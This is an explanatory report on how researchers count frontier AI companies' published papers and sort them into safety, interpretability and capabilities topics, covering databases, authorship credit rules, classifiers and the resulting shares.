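# What Frontier AI Companies Publish: Counting Papers on Safety, Interpretability and Capabilities

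## How papers are counted, credited to companies and sorted by topic

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the main ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They also publish research, including capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research aims to make models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research, in the broadest sense, aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, though researchers differ on what it includes. Several groups have counted the companies' papers and sorted them by topic to learn how much of the published work concerns safety and whether that part is growing.

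People count AI companies' papers for different reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts them to help foundations and governments avoid funding safety research that the companies will do anyway. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) is written for policymakers who need to know which companies matter most in AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses its figures to argue that the companies neglect the harms of products already on the market. Published research is also used to grade companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, and relied largely on public policies, research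 and reporting.

Counting companies' papers by topic takes four steps: collecting a corpus (the set of documents to count), crediting each document to a company, sorting the documents by topic, and calculating shares from the counts.

### Collecting the papers

AI research comes out in several forms. Journals publish articles that referees have approved, often after a long wait. In machine learning, the big annual conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, matter more than journals and also use referees. Most researchers also post preprints, which are papers that no referee has yet approved, on the open server arXiv. The companies' own research pages link to papers and also carry articles that appear nowhere else. Their blog posts range from product news to full experiments. System cards are documents that companies release with new models to describe the models' tests and safeguards.

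Leaving out any of these can change the results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* analyzed all 55,794 papers that the three conferences just named accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 and found 2,328 on safety. Only nine of those concerned control, the study of how to limit the damage that an untrustworthy model can do. The analysis omits workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears, so the low count reflects what conferences publish more than how much interest there is in control.

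Blog posts are hard to classify. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but excluded system cards, promotional posts and posts that duplicated a paper. Delaney and colleagues counted anything a company's website called a paper. In the online discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they explained that they included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", a series of progress notes, for this reason, and acknowledged that Google DeepMind might be stricter about what it calls a paper. Similar notes can therefore count toward one company's total but not another's.

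Most large counts start from a database. Färber and Tampakis (2023) point out in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* that Scopus, a commercial database, mainly covers peer-reviewed journal articles. That makes it a poor fit for a field that publishes largely in conferences and preprints. arXiv has the preprints but no curated record of where authors work. OpenAlex, a free catalog launched in 2022, covers journals, conferences and most arXiv papers, and also records authors' employers. According to OpenAlex, an algorithm matches the affiliation each author lists to an institution. A machine learning engineer at OpenAlex told ROR (2023), the registry that issues identifiers for research organizations, that the catalog had stopped including institutions without a ROR identifier. A search by institution therefore finds a company's papers only if the company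 has a ROR identifier and the algorithm has recognized its name.

For young companies this can fail completely. When Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex for their 2025 study, it held no Anthropic papers, so they collected them from the company's website. Cottier and colleagues had earlier had a milder problem with OpenAI. A search by institution returned 81 works, while a search for the company's name in the raw affiliation text returned 236. They took the titles on OpenAI's research page, matched them to OpenAlex records with similar wording, added the missing OpenAI affiliations by hand, and ended with 163 works. They also noticed that OpenAlex had fewer papers for 2021 and 2022 because one of its main sources had stopped adding new entries in May 2021, so a plot of those years would show a false decline in publishing.

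Even a database that merges several sources can miss many of a company's papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project linked to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines OpenAlex, arXiv and three other sources into a corpus of over 280 million articles, described in ETO's *Documentation*. ETO's *Anthropic* profile lists nine AI articles by the company between 2014 and 2024, four of them on safety. Strauss and colleagues, working from the company's website, counted 62 for January 2020 to March 2025, even after splitting the credit for joint papers. Blog posts and the slightly later cutoff explain only part of that gap. ETO warns that delays in the data affect new companies most, along with those that have only recently begun to publish more.

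OpenAlex has improved since. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, found 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions in OpenAlex than in Scopus, but nearly the same ranking of institutions. They also confirmed that OpenAlex had fixed an old fault that left a paper off an institution's list when the institution's author came after the first hundred names. But their sample covers German institutions in leading journals, which is close to the best case. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) reports that only 49% of African publications have institution data. Institution data for company preprints is probably between the two in completeness.

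Duplicates inflate the count, since one piece of work may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. Cottier and colleagues found that works with identical titles made up 14% of their first list. Matching titles misses papers that were renamed between versions.

### Crediting papers to companies

Many papers have authors from several employers, so counting papers by company requires a rule for assigning credit. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) describes the usual options. Full counting credits a company with one whole paper if any author works there. Fractional counting credits the company with a fraction of the paper equal to its share of the authors. First-author counting credits the whole paper only to the first author's employer.

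In this example, paper A has four authors, and two of them, including the first author, work for the company. Paper B has ten authors, and one of them, who is not the first author, works for the company. Paper C has five authors, who all work for the company.

| Paper | Company authors | Full | Fractional | First-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4, one of them first | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 of 10, not first | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
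| C | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |

All three totals are correct. Full counting measures how many papers a company took part in, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much it contributed. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) treats this distinction as basic to the field. Full counts also add up to more than the number of papers. If paper B's other nine authors work at one university, the university gets credit for a whole paper as well. Fractional counting avoids this. Waltman and van Eck describe a variant that divides a paper equally among organizations instead of authors, which would give the company half of paper B for one author in ten. They prefer dividing by authors in such a case, though that still treats every author as having done the same amount of work.

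First-author counting assumes that the person who did most of the work is listed first. This assumption fails when authors are listed alphabetically, and the method gives a company no credit for supervising a student's project. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* attributes 42 conference safety papers to Google DeepMind when only the organization that led the work gets credit, but 107 when any author's affiliation counts.

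Cottier and colleagues used full counting and thought the choice mattered little to their results, since only 3.6% of their papers involved more than one of the 25 companies they had selected. But that figure leaves out papers that a single company wrote with universities, where full counting gives the company the most extra credit.

The counting rule can change a share as well as a total. In the data of Strauss and colleagues, five companies (the four above plus Microsoft) have 2,540 generative AI papers before any adjustment for authorship, 383 of them on safety and reliability. (The study's tables list the safety papers separately from the rest, although the label suggests otherwise, so the two rows must be added to reach the stated total.) Fractional counting reduces these numbers to 1,527 and 255 and raises the safety share from 15.1% to 16.7%, because the companies' safety papers had,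 on average, a larger proportion of company authors than their other papers. Readers could easily mistake a change of that size between two years for a trend. Yet many bibliometric studies never justify their counting method, according to *Validation of counting methods in bibliometrics* (2020), and there is no common standard for describing one.

Some studies mix rules. Delaney and colleagues, for example, counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an employer. When an author had two employers, Strauss and colleagues assigned the author to one, choosing one of the eleven companies and universities in their study whenever they could. This tilts credit slightly toward those eleven.

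Affiliations can also be wrong. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, a landmark in image recognition, because one of its authors had since moved there. The record's more than 18,000 citations would have badly distorted the company's figures, and they removed it.

Mergers and name changes also affect the counts. DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, but it ran largely on its own until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, to form Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues count DeepMind without Google Brain up to that month and the merged company afterward, so the total can jump in spring 2023 even if researchers wrote no more papers than before. Cottier and colleagues keep DeepMind separate from the rest of Google. Strauss and colleagues combine the two for the whole period, and ETO's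 *Documentation* of its company data describes a general policy of counting subsidiaries under their parent. "Google DeepMind" therefore covers different groups of people across these studies. Facebook's change of name to Meta causes less trouble, as long as the search includes both names.

### Sorting papers by topic

ETO, which wrote its own definition of AI safety research, notes that no authoritative one exists. The definitions in use differ a good deal, and even two people who agree on a definition can get different counts if they apply it differently.

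The easiest way to sort papers by topic is a keyword search, which flags a paper if its title or abstract contains a word from a list. Anyone can repeat the search, but a broad list also flags irrelevant papers. Strauss and colleagues' list includes "control", "testing" and "evaluation", so it wouldflag a paper on controlling a robot arm. About half of the papers they collected contained a listed word, and a language model then rejected around two-thirds of those. A narrow list misses relevant papers. Delaney and colleagues searched arXiv for safety terms in titles, and a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work (research that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings) estimated that the dataset missed about half of it. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers neither had the search terms in their titles nor appeared on the company's website.

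Hand coding, in which people read each paper's title and abstract to decide its topic, handles ambiguous words better. But it is slow, and coders can disagree even when they have a written definition. When CSET researchers independently coded 256 articles that ETO's staff had already judged, the two sets of judgments matched 75% of the time. Those articles came from a pool chosen as possibly relevant to safety, so agreement would likely be higher on a random sample of AI papers.

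A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from examples people have already sorted. ETO's staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand and wrote 83 rough rules, mostly based on words and dates, to produce provisional labels for a larger set. They trained a model on those labels and checked it against human judgments. Of the papers the model flagged, 73.1% were about safety (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of all the safety papers (its recall).

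At those rates, if there are 100 real safety papers, the classifier finds about 80, misses 20, and adds about 29 that do not belong. It reports 109, which is close to the true count because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They may not cancel for a single company. The classifier will tend to overstate the safety share of a company that publishes almost nothing on safety, because many of its papers could be wrongly counted and few could be missed. It will tend to understate the share of a company that publishes mostly on safety, so differences between companies look smaller than they are. A classifier may also miss topics that were rare or absent among its examples, and safety research keeps producing new ones.

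Recent studies use a language model to sort papers by topic. The model reads each title and abstract along with written instructions and picks a category. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used one to divide papers among safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. No one has to label thousands of examples first, and the model can give a reason for each choice. But the result depends on the wording of the instructions and on how a paper's authors describe their work. The model can also make the same mistake on every similar paper, whereas human coders might differ. Delaney and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, propose categories for the papers in their study. It put a paper on "prover-verifier games", in which one model learns to write solutions that another can check, under interpretability. The researchers moved it to human feedback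 when they reviewed the list by hand.

### Two kinds of share

The safety share is the number of safety papers divided by the total number of papers in the corpus. A category share is the number of papers in one safety category, such as interpretability, divided by the number of safety papers.

Suppose a company publishes 100 papers in one year. Ten are about safety, and two of those ten are about interpretability. Its safety share is 10%, and interpretability's category share, meaning its share of the safety papers, is 20%. The next year the company publishes 200 papers, including 12 on safety, six of which are on interpretability. The category share rises to 50% while the safety share falls to 6%, so it would be accurate to report both a growing focus on interpretability and a shrinking focus on safety.

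Delaney and colleagues report each category's share of the 80 safety papers they counted. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people can follow, makes up 24%. Because Delaney and colleagues did not count the companies' other papers, their data cannot be used to work out what share of the companies' papers are about safety.

A company's safety share also depends on which papers are in the total. Strauss and colleagues divide by the number of generative AI papers, which they identify in two ways. For Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, they count only papers with a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they count everything on the research page. An OpenAI robotics paper that uses none of those terms would therefore be counted, but the same paper from Google DeepMind would not.

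## How much the companies publish in total

Calculating the share of papers about safety requires a reliable total, which nobody has for the frontier companies. Two studies come closest. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and his co-authors counted the papers of AI startups, which leaves out Google DeepMind and Meta. Strauss and colleagues counted the generative AI papers of five large companies but probably missed many of Meta's.

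### Papers by AI startups

许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"), describes the Ioannidis study for the newspaper China Science Daily. Ioannidis and his co-authors posted the study in July 2026 on bioRxiv, a preprint server used mainly by biologists. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued above $1 billion) that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if someone at the company was its first author or its corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper and has often led the project. That left 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

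More than half of the companies had no qualifying paper. The average was between six and seven papers per company over the whole period, but few companies were close to that. The top 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. In 2025, the unicorns' papers made up about 0.1% of all AI papers.

Even at OpenAI, a small group did most of the publishing. Only eight of the company's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. This comparison may make OpenAI look more secretive than it is, because the 4,500 include sales staff, lawyers and many engineers whose jobs don't involve writing papers. The rule on author position also gives no credit to people in the middle of an author list, and large AI projects can have hundreds of authors.

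OpenAI's share of citations is an even poorer measure of how much it publishes. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. The data included only an earlier version with no citation count. They credited OpenAI with 17,709 citations, so the missing paper would have raised that total by almost three-quarters while adding just one paper to the count.

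The study has two larger gaps. It excludes Google DeepMind and Meta because neither is a startup, so it covers only two of the four main frontier companies. It also excludes companies' self-published blog posts and technical reports, and papers led by university researchers with help from company staff. Its result is best read as a count of formal papers led by startups.

### Why startups write few papers

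In 2015, Ioannidis drew attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing startup later found to have committed fraud. He wondered whether AI companies followed a similar pattern. He told 许 that it is contradictory for a field supposedly reshaping science to leave no scientific record, because outsiders then cannot tell whether its claims are true and reproducible.

Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, was not surprised by the result. A drug company can publish a finding and still profit from it, because a patent stops competitors from selling the drug. An AI company that publishes a technical advance often gets little in return. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cited the usual cautionary example, Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts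 of the technology, but according to Abdalla, nobody paid Google for it.

Ioannidis led an earlier study that allows a rough test of Ahmed's account. As MedCity News reported, it covered 18 unicorns in digital health, AI, genomics and RNA medicine, and 29 former unicorns, mostly in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. The first group had 425 papers in PubMed, an index of medical research, and the second had 413. That is about 18 papers per company, compared with fewer than seven for the AI unicorns. The difference fits Ahmed's explanation, but the two studies may have used different rules for author position, and drug companies have other reasons to publish, such as convincing doctors. Only 34 of the first group's papers and 47 of the second's were highly cited.

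Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to what the newer study counted. Peer review can take months or years, which is too slow for a startup, so many companies now announce models in blog posts and technical reports and release code or data with them. Ghosh cares less about whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog than about whether it releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to check the work and build on it.

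There is some evidence of such a move before the current boom. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences declined after 2020. It suggests that companies are turning to cheaper and faster outlets, and warns that errors may go uncorrected more often because blog posts have no equivalent of a formal retraction. But the measure is indirect, since it counts a university group with a company grant as industry-funded. The share can also fall while the number of industry-funded papers rises, if the conferences are growing.

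Ghosh is right that a count of formal papers will miss much of what companies publish, but that does not mean their blogs contain a large amount of uncounted research. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from OpenAI and Anthropic and still found only 64 and 62 papers, respectively, over more than five years. At least until early 2025, then, both companies published little compared with a large research institution such as Carnegie Mellon University, which had 878 generative AI papers in the same data.

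### Totals for the largest companies

The figures from Strauss and colleagues are the best available for comparing the companies. The figures cover January 2020 to March 2025 and use fractional counting. The last column, calculated from their totals, shows how many percentage points a company's safety share would move if five of its papers changed from "safety" to "other" or back.

| Company | Generative AI papers | Citations per paper | Effect of reclassifying five papers |
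|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 | 0.5 points |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 1.4 points |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 7.8 points |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 7.8 points |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8.1 points |

Google DeepMind accounts for 63% of the five companies' papers, so combined figures mostly reflect its output, and a change at Google DeepMind alone can shift the combined safety share considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic have so few papers that a handful of doubtful classifications can shift their shares by more than most real changes would. Yearly shares are even less reliable, since 62 papers over five years is about a dozen a year.

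Meta's total is almost certainly too low. Strauss and colleagues collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's, and they say that their sample probably understates the companies' research as a result. Meta has a large, long-established research group, so it is unlikely to have produced only as many generative AI papers as OpenAI and one-fifteenth as many as Google DeepMind.

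Google DeepMind's count of 969 also omits some of its output, because it includes only papers that passed the study's keyword filter for generative AI. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences and found that Google's work there leaned toward speech recognition, machine translation, multi-task learning and federated learning, which trains one model on data kept on many separate devices. Much of that work would not contain the search terms, so the total for all of Google's AI research must be considerably larger. A safety share based on that total would probably be lower, because papers on speech recognition or translation seldom concern safety.

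### The fall between 2023 and 2024

Strauss and colleagues found "some evidence of a broad-based decline" in the number of generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024. Excluding Meta, Google DeepMind's output fell the most, in both number of papers and percentage. Output also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for Google DeepMind's decline. It may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, as journalists have reported, and it has changed from a pure research lab into one that develops Gemini, Google's main AI model.

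Neither explanation accounts for the drop at the universities, which have no commercial model like Gemini to protect. The field also grew in 2024. In the data of Xue and colleagues, the number of papers at the 22 conferences rose 22%, from 20,944 in 2023 to 25,538 in 2024, and the group that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR grew by 31%. Three leading computer science universities are unlikely to have written fewer papers about language models that year, so something in the data probably lowered the 2024 numbers.

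Indexing delay is the most likely explanation for the recorded fall in 2024. The data stop in March 2025, and OpenAlex, which supplied most of the papers, may not yet have added or fully processed many from late 2024. OpenAlex had already produced a false decline in the data of Cottier and colleagues for 2021 and 2022. Every institution that Strauss and colleagues name as falling also depends on OpenAlex, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose papers came largely from their own websites, are not named. But a simple delay should have affected MIT, Stanford and New York University as well, and they are not named either.

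The keyword filter is a less likely cause of the fall in the count. Terms like "LLM" were becoming more common in 2024, so the filter should have caught a growing proportion of papers and raised the count. But the search covered only titles and abstracts, so if OpenAlex had no abstract for a paper, the title alone had to contain one of the terms. A rise in missing abstracts could therefore have lowered the count even if the companies published just as many papers.

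Lost affiliations could explain why the fall was steepest at Google DeepMind. The search used institutional identifiers, and in April 2023 many of the company's researchers began to list their affiliation as "Google DeepMind" instead of "DeepMind" or "Google Research". If OpenAlex's matching algorithm was slow to connect the new name to either of the old identifiers, papers would have dropped out of the count just when the decline appears. Strauss and colleagues do not report checking for this.

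Fractional counting may have contributed too. The plotted numbers credit a company only with its staff's share of each paper's authors, so a fall may partly reflect more work with outside partners. If Google DeepMind's staff made up 80% of the authors on 100 papers one year and 60% on 100 papers the next, its total would fall from 80 to 60 even though it took part in just as many papers.

Counts of arXiv preprints show an increase, contrary to the reported decline. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted AI preprints by the authors' type of employer, using email addresses to fill in missing affiliations. Papers with only industry authors rose by about 48% from 2022 to 2023 and by another 56% from 2023 to 2024, to roughly 1,900. Industry as a whole therefore did not retreat from publishing preprints, but Google DeepMind may still have published less.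 The company averaged about 185 generative AI papers a year in the data of Strauss and colleagues, and losing half of those would hardly show among 1,900.

Most of the broad decline is therefore probably due to flaws in the data. A real fall at Google DeepMind remains plausible, because there is separate reporting that the company has become more reluctant to publish, but the plotted numbers are a poor guide to the size of any real fall. Repeating the search today would show how many papers from 2024 have since appeared in OpenAlex. The peer-reviewed version of the study, which Strauss and colleagues published in IEEE Access in 2026, does not provide that check because it has the same end date and the same total of 9,439 papers as the 2025 preprint.

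Missing papers can make a company's output appear to fall when it hasn't. This distorts the share of papers about safety less than the total count, provided that the missing papers are as likely to be about safety as the rest. That may not hold across companies. If delays remove recent papers from Google DeepMind but not from OpenAI and Anthropic, a combined share for the latest year gives OpenAI and Anthropic too much weight.

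### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The number of AI papers from industry as a whole kept growing through 2025. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* counts 44,832 AI papers on arXiv that year. Industry authors alone wrote 2,594 of them, about 36% more than in 2024, and industry and academic authors together wrote 7,441, about 16% more.

| AI papers on arXiv | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
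|---|---|---|---|
| Industry authors only | 729 | 822 | 2,594 |
| Industry and academic authors | 2,528 | 3,186 | 7,441 |
| All papers, including academic and unknown | 12,520 | 14,805 | 44,832 |

Industry-only papers made up just under 6% of the total in all three years. Companies published more than three times as many preprints by themselves in 2025 as in 2021, but the total grew at about the same rate. The Ioannidis study gives a much lower share, 0.1%, for AI unicorns in 2025. Both figures can be right, because "industry" on arXiv includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and thousands of smaller firms, and the two studies calculate their shares from different sets of AI papers.

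A large caveat is that 16,462 of the 2025 papers, or 37%, have no known affiliation. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 such papers from each year by hand to find out what kinds of papers they were. Each paper in the 2025 sample represents about 330 papers. If one more paper in that sample had come from a company, the estimate for industry would have risen by about an eighth.

None of these figures can be broken down into totals for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The conference data of Xue and colleagues cover only part of 2025, with 18,145 papers so far, so comparing that count with the 25,538 papers of 2024 would show another false decline. Their early figures are also incomplete. They list 264 papers for 2020 in the group that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but NeurIPS alone accepted well over a thousand that year.

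Newer numbers would matter most for Meta. It reorganized its AI teams in the summer of 2025, after the period covered by Strauss and colleagues, and the Ioannidis study excludes it. It is unknown whether Meta now publishes more or less than before, and its earlier total was too incomplete to serve as a baseline.

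## Safety defined as preventing large-scale misuse and accidents

Researchers can avoid the problem of unreliable totals by counting only safety papers and measuring each topic's share. Delaney and colleagues did this in September 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their definition of safety is the narrowest among the main counts of company papers.

### What the definition includes

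The study concerns "safe AI development", which means developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. An example of misuse would be a user getting a model to help design a biological weapon. In an accident, a model could pursue a goal that its developer never wanted. Delaney and colleagues consider this broader than alignment, which usually means getting a system to act as its developer intends. For example, a model that follows every instruction may be aligned in that sense but still help a criminal.

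The definition leaves out several kinds of research that also reduce harm. It excludes work on fixing systems after their release, technical work that supports governance (such as making models harder to steal), and research on wider social defenses (such as using AI to protect computer networks against AI-enabled attacks). It also excludes most work on bias, hate speech and privacy, because the study is about large-scale harm. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge the many papers that test models for stereotypes and privacy violations, but only in a footnote.

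In practice, the boundary between safety research and other research is less clear. Training chatbots on human ratings counts as safety research, although its largest benefit so far has been to make chatbots more helpful. One of the study's examples of poor robustness is facial recognition that works less well for people of color, which many researchers would call bias.

### A forerunner from 2022

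Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, had already tried to measure safety research across the whole field. They used CSET's map of science, which groups papers into clusters based on which ones cite each other. A keyword search found 42 clusters that were mostly about AI and had at least a few papers with safety terms. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. Then they checked a random sample of papers from each remaining cluster and dropped any cluster where less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant to safety.

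The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers. About 6,150 were in clusters on robustness, which concerns systems that usually work well but fail in unusual conditions or under attack. Another 5,000 were in clusters on interpretability. The last 4,040 were in clusters on reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be, often from people, instead of having programmers specify it. The map had over 1.9 million papers in AI clusters, so Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research.

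That figure is rough. Weighting each cluster by the proportion of relevant papers in its sample reduces it to about 12,700 safety papers, or 0.7% of the total, but including safety papers from other clusters would raise the number. The estimates from the samples are also uncertain. For one cluster of 1,352 papers, the main text gives the relevant share as 81% and the appendix gives it as 56%, a difference of about 340 papers.

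The share has risen a lot since then, at least at the main conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that it was 1.0% of accepted papers in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. These figures cover all authors, so they don't show how the share changed at the companies.

Toner and Acharya divided their papers by country and region, not by company. Their categories had a more direct influence, since Delaney and colleagues consulted their report when drawing up a list of safety topics. Toner and Acharya also noticed a problem that came up again later: reward learning fitted awkwardly under "safety" because much of it seemed intended to make robots more responsive to users.

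### Selecting and sorting the company papers

Delaney and colleagues chose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as arguably the leading developers of advanced AI, but acknowledged that Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google would also qualify by some criteria. The study covers January 2022 to July 2024, the period just before and after ChatGPT's release, so it does not show the companies' current priorities.

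The researchers took papers from the companies' websites and from their own search of arXiv titles. To decide whether each paper was relevant, they read its title and abstract, and more of the paper if they were unsure.

A paper on a company's website could qualify whatever its title, but a paper that appeared only on arXiv needed one of the search terms. This put companies that listed fewer papers on their websites at a disadvantage, and it affected some topics more than others. For example, Google DeepMind had worked on Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate and compete, but the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the terms. This is one reason the study found no papers on multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this and add that senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the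 board of a foundation that supports such research.

For the categories, they reviewed existing research agendas and consulted experts, and settled on 11. Each paper went into the one that fitted best.

A single classification decision matters a lot in a category with only two or three papers. In the online discussion of the study, Delaney explained that GPT-4o had put the paper "Discovering Agents" under interpretability, while the researchers chose safety by design, where it makes up half of the category.

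### What the companies published

The corrected version of the study has 80 papers. The first version, which contained a coding error, had 61.

| Category | Aim of the research | First version | Corrected version | Category share (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Improve the use of human judgments in training | 21 | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into understandable concepts | 17 | 19 | 24% |
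| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts by AI to gain power | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Make models report what they believe | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find safer alternatives to current methods | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 0 | 2 | 3% |
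| Model organisms | Build simple models with dangerous traits to study them | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability together make up 50 of the 80 papers. This count doesn't measure how much of that work was about safety, because better feedback also makes a product more useful.

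Delaney and colleagues released the corrected version on September 25, 2024, and apologized for the error. The first version had missed almost a quarter of the papers in the final set. The correction added ten papers on human feedback, more than in all the other categories combined, and increased that category's lead over interpretability from four papers to 12. Interpretability gained two papers, but its share fell from 28% to 24%. Unlearning went from no papers to two, so readers of the first version would have wrongly concluded that the companies had published nothing on it.

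The four largest categories are the same, in the same order, before and after the correction, and the shares of robustness and safety evaluations hardly moved. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to which topics were common or rare, but not to differences of a few percentage points. A zero in the table is weak evidence that a company did no work on a topic.

The corrected data still have known omissions. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study on the forum LessWrong in *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed three of the company's papers that the study had missed. He named two more that would qualify under a looser definition, and argued that the study had defined human feedback just as loosely. Adding only the first three would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 27%, reversing about two-thirds of the drop caused by the correction. Delaney sensibly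 declined to add them, because adding papers for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent.

### Differences between the companies

In the first version of the study, Anthropic had written 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had written the other five between them. Conmy's three papers would raise that five to eight, leaving Anthropic with a much smaller lead.

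Other counts rank the companies differently. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 conference papers on safety, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project by the research group Arb Research, lists selected papers and blog posts from a single year. Anthropic has the most with 21, followed by Google DeepMind with 14, OpenAI with 13 and Meta with 6. Anthropic's rank probably differs partly because it publishes much of its research on its own website instead of sending it to conferences. It was also founded only in 2021, so it has had fewer years to publish conference papers.

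Stein-Perlman called counting papers "crude" because it doesn't account for their quality. The follow-up, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, draws partly on data from Delaney and colleagues but selects papers more strictly, with a focus on existential risk. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score each paper so that the companies' output could be compared by quality, but gave up mainly because finding people to do the scoring looked too hard. The list also leaves out most papers that companies wrote with outside researchers, and Stein-Perlman described the spreadsheet as unreliable.

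### Why the study gives no safety share

The percentages in the table are each category's share of the safety papers. The study gives no total for all papers, so we can't calculate safety's share from it alone. Strauss and colleagues counted 1,095 generative AI papers from the same three companies, but over 63 months rather than 31, and they credited papers to companies differently. Dividing the 80 safety papers by that total gives about 7%, but because of these differences the figure means very little. The two studies are also not fully independent. Strauss and colleagues cite Delaney and colleagues for their lists of papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, so a paper missing from those lists may be missing from both studies.

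### What companies gain from each kind of research

Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics companies have reason to work on. They considered three incentives: reputation among customers and job candidates, current or expected regulation, and whether the research makes the company's products more useful. They explained their reasoning for each case but did not give scores.

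Training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, reduces embarrassing answers and may help a company comply with laws on harmful content. Making AI more robust lets a company sell it for riskier uses, such as surgical robots or driverless cars. Safety evaluations help satisfy regulators, but a company that designs its own tests may make them too easy. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because testers may expect more business if their tests are easier to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support evaluations regardless of how much the companies do themselves.

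The case for model organisms is much weaker from a company's point of view. Headlines about a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public, and the results could encourage new regulation or hurt the company in court, since a company that knew of a danger is easier to find negligent. A LessWrong commenter on Stein-Perlman's post objected that this depends on the results, because if researchers tried to produce a dangerous model and found it difficult, that would suggest alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation. The objection is reasonable, but a company has to decide whether to do the research before it knows the results.

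If systems from several companies cause harm by interacting, it may be unclear which company is responsible, so each has less reason to work on multi-agent safety. Safety by design includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. This work may take many years, and the resulting systems could be less capable than ordinary ones.

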